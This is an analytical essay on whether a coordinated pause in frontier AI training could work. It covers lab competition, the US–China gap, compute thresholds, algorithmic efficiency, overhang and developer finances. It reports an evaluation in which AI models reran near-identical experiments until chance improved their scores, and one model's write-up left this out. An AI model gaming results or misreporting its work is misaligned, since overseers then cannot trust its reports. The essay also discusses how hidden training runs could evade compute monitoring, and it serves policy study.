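In the working-paper version of the article on AI and growth, Jones (2026) argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner, because someone who breaks one link can do great damage. An AI that was superhuman only at software could not cure cancer without laboratories and trials, but a criminal could use it to hack the financial system or a virology lab. If Jones is right, the first years of a pause would postpone more danger than benefit, which strengthens the case for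 delay.

Even a 0.7 percentage point reduction is far from guaranteed. It depends on whether researchers can use the pause to make AI safer and whether everyone capable of training a dangerous model has stopped.

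## What competition does to whoever stops

A developer that stops training while others continue can lose most of its business even if its customers lose nothing. Suppose an insurer pays an AI company $1 million a year for the model behind its claims assistant. The company pauses, a rival releases a better model at the same price, and the insurer switches. The insurer now has a better assistant, and its $1 million a year goes to the rival instead of the company that paused.

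### Pausing alone and pausing together

The next example uses invented numbers. Developers A and B serve a market that brings in $10 billion a year after the cost of running the models, and each spends $2 billion a year on training. They split the customers equally as long as their models are equally good. A developer that pauses alone saves the cost of training but keeps only a tenth of the customers.

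| A | B | Yearly profits of A and B, in billions | The same, with a $3 billion penalty for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains | Trains | $3 and $3 | $0 and $0 |
| Pauses | Trains | $1 and $7 | $1 and $4 |
| Trains | Pauses | $7 and $1 | $4 and $1 |
| Pauses | Pauses | $5 and $5 | $5 and $5 |

Without a penalty, each developer earns $2 billion more by training, whatever the other does. Both therefore train and earn $3 billion each, although each would earn $5 billion if neither trained. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With the $3 billion penalty, each developer instead earns $1 billion more by pausing. If inspectors caught only half of all violators, the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion to make pausing more profitable.

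When A pauses alone, its profit falls by two thirds, but the two companies' combined profit rises from $6 billion to $8 billion because only one pays for training. Customers still get new models from B. They might suffer later if B used its 90% market share to raise prices.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 staff at the leading companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow AI development. They wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated pause, and five days later it released Fable 5. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) takes this as a sign that leading firms won't slow down voluntarily. That seems right, but the release reveals little about Anthropic's sincerity,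 because a company that wanted everyone to stop would still release its model if it expected its rivals to carry on.

Developers that care more about safety than profit can end up in the same position. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) imagines a company that sees an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI quickly itself, and 60 percent if a rival does. Stopping alone would then lower that chance by 20 percentage points. But every developer can believe that it is the safest, even though at most one of them can be.

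### How quickly customers leave

In the example, a developer that pauses alone would have to keep more than 30 percent of the market to earn as much as it would by training. Whether a real developer could do that depends on how attached its customers are to older models.

*The AI Colander* (Tunguz, 2026) finds that a frontier model stays in first place for about 41 days, roughly the length of Anthropic's six-week delay. Tunguz, an investor, places customer retention in AI between that of a mobile game and that of a social network. But many people keep using a model that does what they need even after it loses first place.

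*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah, Clark and colleagues, 2026), the largest published usage study, supports both points. It covers more than 100 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives its users access to many companies' models. The study grouped each model's users by when they started. Some early groups kept using the model far longer than later groups, which left in large numbers. Open-weight models grew from almost no share of the tokens in 2024 to about 30 percent.

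a16z's *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect*, from the investment firm that took part in the study, explains the pattern by what the users needed. The early group has a problem that no previous model could solve, and it stays with the first one that can. Later users are more often experimenting, or already have a tool that works, so they move on when something newer appears.

If this is right, a developer that paused alone would keep a core of old customers but win few new ones, a serious handicap in a growing market. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company starts with half the market, then keeps 60 percent of its customers and gains none over two years, while the market doubles. Its share falls from 50 to 15 percent, half the 30 percent it would need in the earlier example.

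OpenRouter's users probably switch more readily than most, because they can change models without opening a new account. A bank that has spent a year getting a model through its security checks will switch more slowly. But a bank that hasn't yet chosen a model has little reason to choose one whose developer has stopped improving it.

### How close the rivals are

Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The first estimate fits Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so OpenAI's lead over the other three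 equaled about two to four months of progress. The margins of error are wider than these gaps, so the order of the four models is uncertain.

Chinese developers have been further behind. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December. The gap may be smaller for cyberattack skills. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found recent open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

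Estimates of the gap vary partly because researchers define it differently. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that developers release models in jumps, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two earlier leaders. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026. That was above GPT-5, which was eight and a half months old, and below Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old. Either age could serve as the gap. Instead, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend line. A line rising 14 points a year from GPT-5's score would put the gap at about seven months.

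Percentages are even harder to interpret. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives Stanford's AI Index figure of 2.7 percent for the gap, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3 percent in October. A small percentage can hide a large difference if both models are near the top of the scale. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent on one set of school maths problems, but they scored 44 and 78 percent on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language.

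For a while in July, the gap between American and Chinese AI seemed to have almost closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 placed above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking and cost 40 percent less. The policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk put the gap at "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

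By December, American models were clearly ahead on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The entrepreneur Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), gives scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, 62 each for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. The firm had replaced many of its tests in late October, and the same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the old ones. Qi thinks the new tests, which include more software engineering and scientific research, reveal a difference that the old ones missed. CAISI's results are consistent with this, since DeepSeek V4 Pro was roughly level with leading American models on the tests that DeepSeek reported but behind on several others.

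### What happens if only the United States stops

Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. That matches most measurements from the first half of 2026, but it may now be too short, because American companies and the US government have made it harder for Chinese developers to follow.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes two obstacles for Chinese AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing distillation of their models. Since 19 November, a US rule has also required licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but has not done so, partly because of the safeguards against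 distillation. The chip rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. These details come from unnamed people familiar with the companies.

A longer interval between releases lets a developer fall further behind, even if each new model is as good as before. Suppose a Chinese model is six months behind American models on the day of its release. If American progress continues steadily, the model is 12 months behind just before its successor arrives six months later. With a year between releases, it falls 18 months behind.

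A Chinese company that relies on distilling American models could use them to catch up during an American pause, but it would then have no better model to learn from. So China might need more time to take a clear lead than to catch up. Nobody has measured how much more, and Chinese developers could respond by investing in original methods. Z.ai has already released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models with three or four times as many parameters.

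The number of possible successors also limits what one country can achieve by pausing alone. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of Chinese ones, any of which might produce the next surprise. Hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before early 2025. Scher and colleagues expect that even if both countries stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years unless the pause were enforced worldwide.

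### Prices under a shared ceiling

A coordinated pause could keep the leaders from being overtaken but still cost them much of their profit. Whether they keep their lead depends on the rule. If governments set a ceiling on capability, as in Plan A, developers below it can keep training until they reach it. Given the gaps measured in 2026, many would get there within about a year. Under MIRI's draft treaty, most could never catch up, because the treaty limits the compute used to train a new model. Kimi K2.5 was already behind the frontier, yet Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly six times that limit.

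Under a shared ceiling, competition would push prices down towards the cost of running the models. Suppose a task costs $1 to run and the leader charges $3 because no other model can do it. Once several companies' models can do the task, each company has a reason to undercut the others, and the price might fall to $1.10. An existing customer then saves $1.90 per task, which the leader loses. A customer who values the task at $2 would not have bought it before and now gains 90 cents at nobody's expense. Society as a whole is better off, but the leader loses 95 percent of its margin.

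New competitors could make a coordinated pause worse for the leaders than the race. In the two-developer example, the market still brings in $10 billion after running costs if both pause, so each earns $5 billion. If new competitors cut that total to $4 billion, each would earn at most $2 billion, less than the $3 billion it earns when both keep training. The prisoner's dilemma would disappear, because the leaders would no longer prefer a joint pause even if they trusted each other completely.

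Open-weight models already put pressure on prices, because anyone with enough chips can run them and sell access. In July, a task cost an average of $0.95 with Kimi K3, $1.06 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 with Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis figures reported by the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce. Some of the difference may reflect running costs rather than profit, since larger models and longer answers need more computation. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost from 53 percent less to 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, depending on the test.

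A cheaper model can take business from a better one long before it performs as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt at a task costs $1 with the leading model and 10 cents with an open-weight model that succeeds 65 percent of the time. A company could try the cheap model first and pay for the leading one only on the 35 percent of tasks where the first attempt fails. The average cost per task would be 45 cents, plus the cost of detecting failures, and the leading developer would lose about two thirds of its revenue from the company.

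Prices might not fall all the way to running costs. If demand for existing models grew faster than the supply of chips, chip owners could charge more. The recent trend in prices is also not a good guide to prices during a pause. Tunguz finds that the price of a given level of capability falls roughly tenfold a year, but some of that drop comes from newly trained models that do the same work with less computation, and a pause would restrict those.

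A freeze on training, unlike a shared ceiling, would preserve the leaders' advantage over anyone who hadn't caught up when it began. Fudan University quotes the analyst Holger Mueller, who wondered whether Anthropic wanted a pause to freeze the competitive landscape. That suspicion makes much more sense for a freeze than for a ceiling. Even under a freeze, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have to compete with one another on price, because their best models are so close.

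### Why companies can't simply agree to stop

In the two-developer example, a joint pause raises combined profits from $6 billion to $10 billion, and customers stop getting better models. Competition law exists largely to prevent such agreements. Jointly holding back quality can harm customers much as price-fixing does, and judges may give little weight to the safety motive.

Customers could sue developers that slowed down together, and might cite the developers' public support for a slowdown as evidence of an illegal agreement. Regulators could reduce this risk by publishing guidance on what companies may discuss, or lawmakers could exempt safety talks from competition law.

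Companies that want a coordinated pause have two reasons to ask for legislation. A pause required by law would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than making an agreement among themselves. It would also penalize companies that kept training, which would make pausing the better choice. But national legislation can't bind foreign competitors.

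### The national security objection

Amodei's first reason for rejecting a pause is that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Anthropic makes the same case in a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, arguing that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI so that they can shape its rules.

A verified agreement with China would address the fear that China will overtake the United States during a pause, but not the desire for the United States to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". American companies' existing models might remain the best for some time, but the United States could no longer extend its lead and would share control of the rules with China.

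Whether that is acceptable depends on what one thinks the winner would get. MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to escape anyone's control, in which case finishing first is worth nothing. Amodei believes people can build it safely, so for him it matters a great deal who does. Better inspections wouldn't settle their disagreement about whether it can be controlled.

Inspections would matter to a government that was willing to stop if its rival did. Fudan University doubts that they can work, because companies can train models inside private data centres and outsiders can hardly detect a new algorithm. It also notes that the US Department of Defense agreed in May to put eight companies' AI on its classified networks, where foreign inspectors would be least welcome. MIRI relies on tracking chips, which is a good answer for large training runs because they need thousands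 of chips from a few suppliers, but a much weaker one for detecting new algorithms.

Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. The controls delay Chinese rivals, which gives American developers more room to slow down. But the controls also give China a reason to reject any agreement that would fix its companies in second place. China could more easily accept a shared ceiling, since its developers could reach it, but they would need enough chips to do so.

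### Belrose's case that a pause would backfire

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would probably increase the danger. She expected any realistic pause to leave out some countries, because each would gain economically and militarily by refusing to join or by cheating. Development would then move to places with looser rules. The least cautious researchers would be the first to leave, and some could work remotely for foreign labs without moving. As other countries caught up, the pausing governments would also come under pressure to lift the restrictions quickly, even though lifting them gradually would be safer.

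She also estimated the overhang, assuming that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every two and a half years. Developers returning after five years could then buy four times as much for the same money. She thought researchers would learn little about making advanced AI safe if they could study only models as weak as GPT-4.

The part about weak models is outdated because existing models are now far more capable. The estimate of computing power applies to a pause that doesn't restrict chip development, but MIRI's treaty would restrict it. Her argument about other countries is still strong against a pause by the United States alone. Because rivals are six months to a year behind, the deadline she describes would come early.

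Belrose opposes a worldwide pause too, because she thinks institutions powerful enough to enforce one would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny. MIRI accepts that its treaty would open some routes to authoritarian abuse, but considers that risk smaller than the risk on the current path. Governments could reduce the risk of abuse by limiting enforcement to the few countries and companies able to train frontier models now, though MIRI estimates that somebody else would then catch up in only a couple of years.

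## How algorithmic progress weakens a limit on training

Even if every country joined a pause and nobody cheated, a compute threshold would do less to limit AI capabilities each year. It caps the computation used in a training run, but researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation. An amount that produced a mediocre model in the first year of a pause could, some years later, produce one better than any that existed when the pause began.

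### More capability from the same computation

Suppose a model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a year later training efficiency has doubled, so a developer can match it with 5 × 10²⁴. A developer who still uses 10²⁵ FLOP now gets a model as good as one that would have taken 2 × 10²⁵ with the old methods. A legal limit on FLOP does not prevent this.

Some of these savings come from a model's design. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its parameters for each fragment of text, which cuts the compute needed by roughly half. Other savings come from better data. Developers once trained on barely filtered web pages, but they now remove junk, adjust the mix of sources and generate artificial examples of the tasks they care about. The researcher Anson Ho suggests in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that better data may account for most of the measured gains.

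Distillation can save even more compute. DistilBERT, an early small language model, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the larger model it learned from and took about 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. In a pause the larger models would already exist, so developers could do this without any new frontier run, but the new models would be at most as capable as the ones they copied.

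### How fast efficiency improves

For a while the standard figure was a threefold gain each year. It comes from a 2024 Epoch AI paper by Ho and others, who analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, for a total gain of about 22,000-fold. The uncertainty was large, and a later calculation with updated data put the yearly gain anywhere between 1.5 and 64 times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still takes its range of two to six times a year from a 2024 study.

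Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale of capability, estimates by its main method that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. A more direct method, which looks for newer models that matched an older one with less compute, gives about tenfold a year, with individual results ranging from 2 to 400.

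In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, studied models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them. The median line implied that the compute needed fell 16-fold each year, and a weighted average implied nearly 60-fold. Scher's best guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

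A commenter objected that the method was unreliable because the lines for different levels implied yearly gains anywhere from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The commenter also suspected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher removed both, which lowered the average gain to 44-fold and left the median about the same. The commenter still doubted the evidence but disagreed much less about the rate, and when pressed for a forecast, expected the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold in a year.

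Scher measured catch-up progress, meaning how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability. This can be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers can distil the leader's model and copy its methods, and they know that the goal is attainable. During a pause, the catch-up rate would apply until permitted runs matched the best existing models. To go further, developers would need new ideas, and progress might well slow.

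At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay the same. This figure excludes gains from better data, which Ho considers very important. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* questions the apparent agreement of three sources on a three- to fourfold gain a year. These sources may not measure the same thing, since one uses training compute and another uses the prices people pay for models.

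Ho's best guess is now that algorithmic progress, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 50-fold. Ho jokes that the answer might change from day to day.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

A pause might automatically slow this progress if many of the gains depend on large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated this by training small models with and without particular innovations. Together, these innovations increased the small models' efficiency less than 10-fold. Adding published estimates for several others brought the total gain to less than 100-fold, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 paper.

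They found most of the missing gain in the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a weak level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a stronger one. Extending both designs' trends to the scale of training in 2023, the researchers estimate that the switch alone made training about 350 times as efficient. They attribute a further factor of 3.7 to developers learning to balance model size against the amount of training text. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the progress the researchers could explain.

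If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what looked like a steady series of inventions was a couple of inventions that became more valuable as developers spent more on training. A limit on compute would stop their value from growing. It would also make such inventions harder to find, since a method that helps only in huge training runs shows little benefit in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may slow algorithmic progress substantially.

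But their largest models had only 29 million parameters, and the extension to 2023 covers about five orders of magnitude they did not test. They also ran no experiments on data. Ho points out that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated their gains at about 10²² FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the limit in MIRI's treaty, so developers working just under that limit would keep all of those gains. They would lose only the further gains from larger runs and any methods that can't be discovered without such runs.

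### How long a threshold lasts

Let F be the training compute of the best existing model, C the threshold, and g the factor by which efficiency improves each year. After t years, a run of C FLOP achieves as much as a run of C × gᵗ FLOP would have at the start. It matches the best existing model when C × gᵗ equals F, so

t = ln(F/C) / ln(g)

With MIRI's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, F/C is about 5 for gpt-oss-120B, 100 for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and 500 for one trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

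| Yearly gain (g) | Nearest estimate | Years if F/C = 5 | Years if F/C = 100 | Years if F/C = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Gundlach, with data and model size fixed | 4.0 | 11.4 | 15.3 |
| 3 | The 2024 paper | 1.5 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 10 | Ho's best guess | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 20 | Scher's best guess for catch-up | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

These are the times until a permitted run matches existing models, after which permitted runs can surpass them. With a threefold yearly gain and F/C at 100, a run at the limit would match the best existing model after about four years. A year later, it would be equivalent to a run with three times that model's training compute. Across Ho's whole range of yearly gains, from 2-fold to 50-fold, the same limit could keep permitted runs behind the best existing model for more than six years at the low end or little more than one at the high end.

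The rate of progress matters much more than the threshold. Lowering the limit to a tenth adds about two years of delay if efficiency triples each year, but only one year if it rises tenfold. To stop permitted models from improving, governments would have to divide the threshold by the yearly efficiency gain every year. At a threefold gain, MIRI's limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP in five years, which is below the level at which its draft treaty starts to require permission. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lets the parties change the thresholds after the treaty takes effect, but each reduction would prohibit additional ordinary work, such as training a small model for a hospital.

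The formula's times are probably somewhat too long, because developers trained the best existing models with methods that were already out of date when the pause began. Suppose developers used 10²⁶ FLOP to train the best model one year before the pause, and efficiency tripled during that year. Matching that model at the start of the pause would take a third as much compute, so the threshold would hold for 3.2 years instead of 4.2. Developers can also make up some of the remaining difference by letting a smaller model reason for longer.

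Better training methods would also help developers who break the rules. A cluster of 16 H100 chips, the largest that MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored, could perform about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year, half the legal maximum for a single run. If efficiency tripled each year, a hidden run of that size would match existing models less than eight months after runs at the legal maximum did. In practice it would take longer, because developers rarely get a model right in a single year-long attempt.

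*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, considers several countermeasures. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, reduce their permitted size, or ask internet providers to look for traffic between clusters that are training a model together. These measures would only help for a while. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model.

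### How far a pause would slow the research

Governments could gain more time by slowing algorithmic research. If a year's progress took two years instead, a threshold would hold for twice as long. For example, one that would have held for two years at a tenfold yearly gain would hold for four.

Stopping large runs would have some of this effect. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas work well in small experiments but disappoint in large ones. Other ideas work only in larger models. Training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of effort, so a researcher restricted to models of that size might have dropped the idea.

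But a pause would free a lot of computing power for smaller experiments. The compute for one run of 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for 10,000 runs of 10²² FLOP. Developers would also already have methods they had discovered but not yet used. Progress would therefore be unlikely to stop, though no experiment has measured how much it would slow.

Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research, as in MIRI's treaty, to restrain AI for more than a few months. Inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips, so Barnett suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Few people can advance the frontier, so other governments might notice if a state recruited many of them for a secret programme. The system would fail if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate, or if governments kept inspectors out of classified projects.

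If Ho is right about data, a ban on new algorithms would also miss much of the progress. A company that filters and rewrites documents to teach an assistant about insurance uses many of the same techniques as one preparing data for a stronger general model. A ban broad enough to cover both would make it harder to adapt existing models.

### Existing models as AI researchers

Restrictions on human researchers would matter much less if existing models could do the research. A model that took 10,000 chips to train can run on a handful, so to prevent this, governments would have to monitor how people use models almost everywhere. Public evidence suggests that models can help AI researchers but can't yet replace them.

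*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new post-training method. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain over a strong baseline. But it made training much slower, and at equal running time it achieved only 15 percent. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

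Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only in passing and Sol's left it out, so a lab that relied on such work would need people to check all of it. The published method was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding it. Models evidently have trouble both coming up with good ideas and carrying them out.

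A single method is a narrow basis for judging all of AI research, but other tests support the same conclusion. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents tried to answer the central questions of unpublished papers, using six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported in November that five models fell short of the target on 25 machine-learning research challenges. Each agent had 12 hours and access to H100 chips, and had to devise its own experiments and measures of success.

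Google does not think its own model has reached this point either. According to FutureSearch, Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for automating and for accelerating machine-learning research as not reached. FutureSearch estimates about a 30 percent chance that Google DeepMind will report reaching one of these thresholds by late 2027.

Even partial help from existing models shortens the time that a threshold holds. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the share of working days on which contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 percent a year later. This work is engineering rather than invention, but if existing models let researchers make progress 50 percent faster, a threshold that would have held for 4.2 years would hold for only 2.8. During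 a pause, labs would also still have any stronger models that they had finished but not released, and outsiders can't test those.

Forecasts of runaway progress rely on a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research and the research produces still better AI. Ho describes the strength of this loop with a number r, defined so that doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ. Progress accelerates by itself if r is above 1, and the loop dies out if r is below 1. Published estimates of r range from below 1 to above it.

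While a threshold held, the loop would be weak, because the models doing the research could become more numerous as chips and efficiency improved, but not more capable, except through post-training and better scaffolds. Once permitted runs surpassed existing models, each generation of AI researchers could help train a better one. Even then, a July report on Epoch AI's list gives a reason to expect slower acceleration. Millions of virtual researchers are useful only if something can divide the work among them and combine the results.

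### What accumulates during a pause

Critics expect an overhang to make the end of a pause dangerous, a worry that early readers of *AI Summer Harvest* raised. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that growth continued through a three-year pause and efficiency tripled each year, capacity would rise almost 18-fold and efficiency 27-fold. Together, these gains would let developers train with the equivalent of about 475 times as much compute as before the pause, perhaps in their first large run.

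AI would still be behind where it would have been without the pause. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. With a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 3,400-fold over three years. The jump after the pause would equal roughly 2.3 years of ordinary progress in a single step. That speed would be dangerous because safety researchers would have no intermediate models to study and everyone else would have little time to adjust.

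Anton Leicht sees today's minimal compute overhang as one sign that AI is developing reasonably well, and as a reason not to interrupt it. It is believable that the overhang is minimal today, since Epoch AI notes that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and little computing power can be lying idle. A pause could therefore create an overhang where there is hardly any now. But Leicht also expects a pause to reduce investment in data centres, which would mean that fewer chips pile up, so his two objections partly weaken each other.

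One of Leicht's critics replies that compute matters much less than the acceleration that will come when AI takes over research from people. If AI can drive progress that fast without much more compute, models that existed when a pause began might soon do so during it, and a limit on training would not hold for long. If research needs ever more compute, as Ho is inclined to think, the limit slows progress more effectively, but the chips that accumulate during the pause matter more when it ends.

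Other supporters answer that a proper pause would limit chips and algorithms too, as MIRI's treaty does. If computing capacity stayed flat and research limits held efficiency gains to a factor of 1.5 a year, developers would end a three-year pause with the equivalent of only 3.4 times as much compute. Governments could also raise the threshold in steps, if they could still enforce it, so that developers couldn't use the whole increase at once.

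However, strict limits on chips would also ration the existing models that people would rely on during a pause. Epoch AI finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and hospitals and insurers would need similar growth to use existing models more widely. But many of the same chips could train a frontier model as soon as the pause ended. MIRI's idea of connecting the chips too slowly for training would not prevent this if someone replaced the cables.

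## Investment and adoption decisions that assume better models

Developers are paying for chips because they expect better models to bring in far more revenue. During a pause, they would still have to pay for the chips but would not have the better models. A pause would also disrupt the plans of firms that use AI. Some may be waiting for a better model before they adopt AI, and others have already adopted it because they expect one.

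### What a model earns before its successor replaces it

An AI developer can lose money even when each of its models is profitable, because it is also paying to develop the next one. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* (2026) examines an example of Amodei's in which each model earns twice what it cost to train. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model that earns $2 billion the next year, after running costs. In that year it also spends $5 billion on a successor, so it loses $3 billion. A year later the successor earns $10 billion, but the next model costs $25 billion and the loss grows to $15 billion. If the developer had not trained a new model that year, it would have made $10 billion.

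A frontier model may be replaced before it earns back its development cost. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate OpenAI's finances from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was its flagship model. OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent $4 billion on inference, for a gross profit of $2 billion. It had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. At half a billion dollars a month, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to repay that sum, but OpenAI replaced it after four. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

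A pause by every developer would have removed that pressure. Over two years at the same rate, GPT-5 would have earned a gross profit of $12 billion, but staff, marketing and administration would have used up most of it. By the same estimates, those costs left OpenAI at roughly break-even for the period, before counting research spending.

Anthropic's business looks stronger. The company published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, ahead of a planned stock-market listing, and added third-quarter results a week later. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives the main figures for the first half of the year. The operating loss below is calculated from later totals in *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a private-company research firm.

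| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Cost of serving customers | 2.4 |
| Research and development | 9.7 |
| Everything else | 4.9 |
| Operating loss | 0.7 |

Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, compared with roughly 30 cents at OpenAI in late 2025. Part of the difference is probably due to accounting, since the OpenAI estimate includes free users, who accounted for 40 to 50 percent of its inference spending. The $9.7 billion that Kahn describes entirely as computing costs probably includes salaries, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a smaller total for all of Anthropic's computing.

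If a pause had let Anthropic halve its research spending without losing revenue, the loss of $0.7 billion would have become a profit of about $4.2 billion. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), renting short-term compute turned a second-quarter profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss. To the extent that Anthropic rented those chips to serve customers, it could have saved money during a pause by using its own research chips instead.

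### Higher profits and lower share prices

A company can earn more and still lose much of its market value, because shareholders pay for profits they expect many years ahead. If profit next year is P and then grows at a rate g for ever, and investors require a yearly return r, the company is worth

value = P / (r − g)

A hypothetical developer with a profit of $10 billion next year, growing 8 percent a year, is worth $500 billion if investors require a 10 percent return. In this example, a pause doubles its profit to $20 billion a year by saving on training. When the pause ends, profit returns to $10 billion and then grows 8 percent a year.

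| What investors expect | Value of the company, in billions |
|---|---|
| No pause | $500 |
| A one-year pause | $473 |
| A five-year pause | $386 |
| A permanent pause, with profit growing 2 percent a year from $20 billion | $250 |

In all three pauses, the developer doubles its immediate profit but loses 5 to 50 percent of its value, depending mostly on how long the pause is expected to last.

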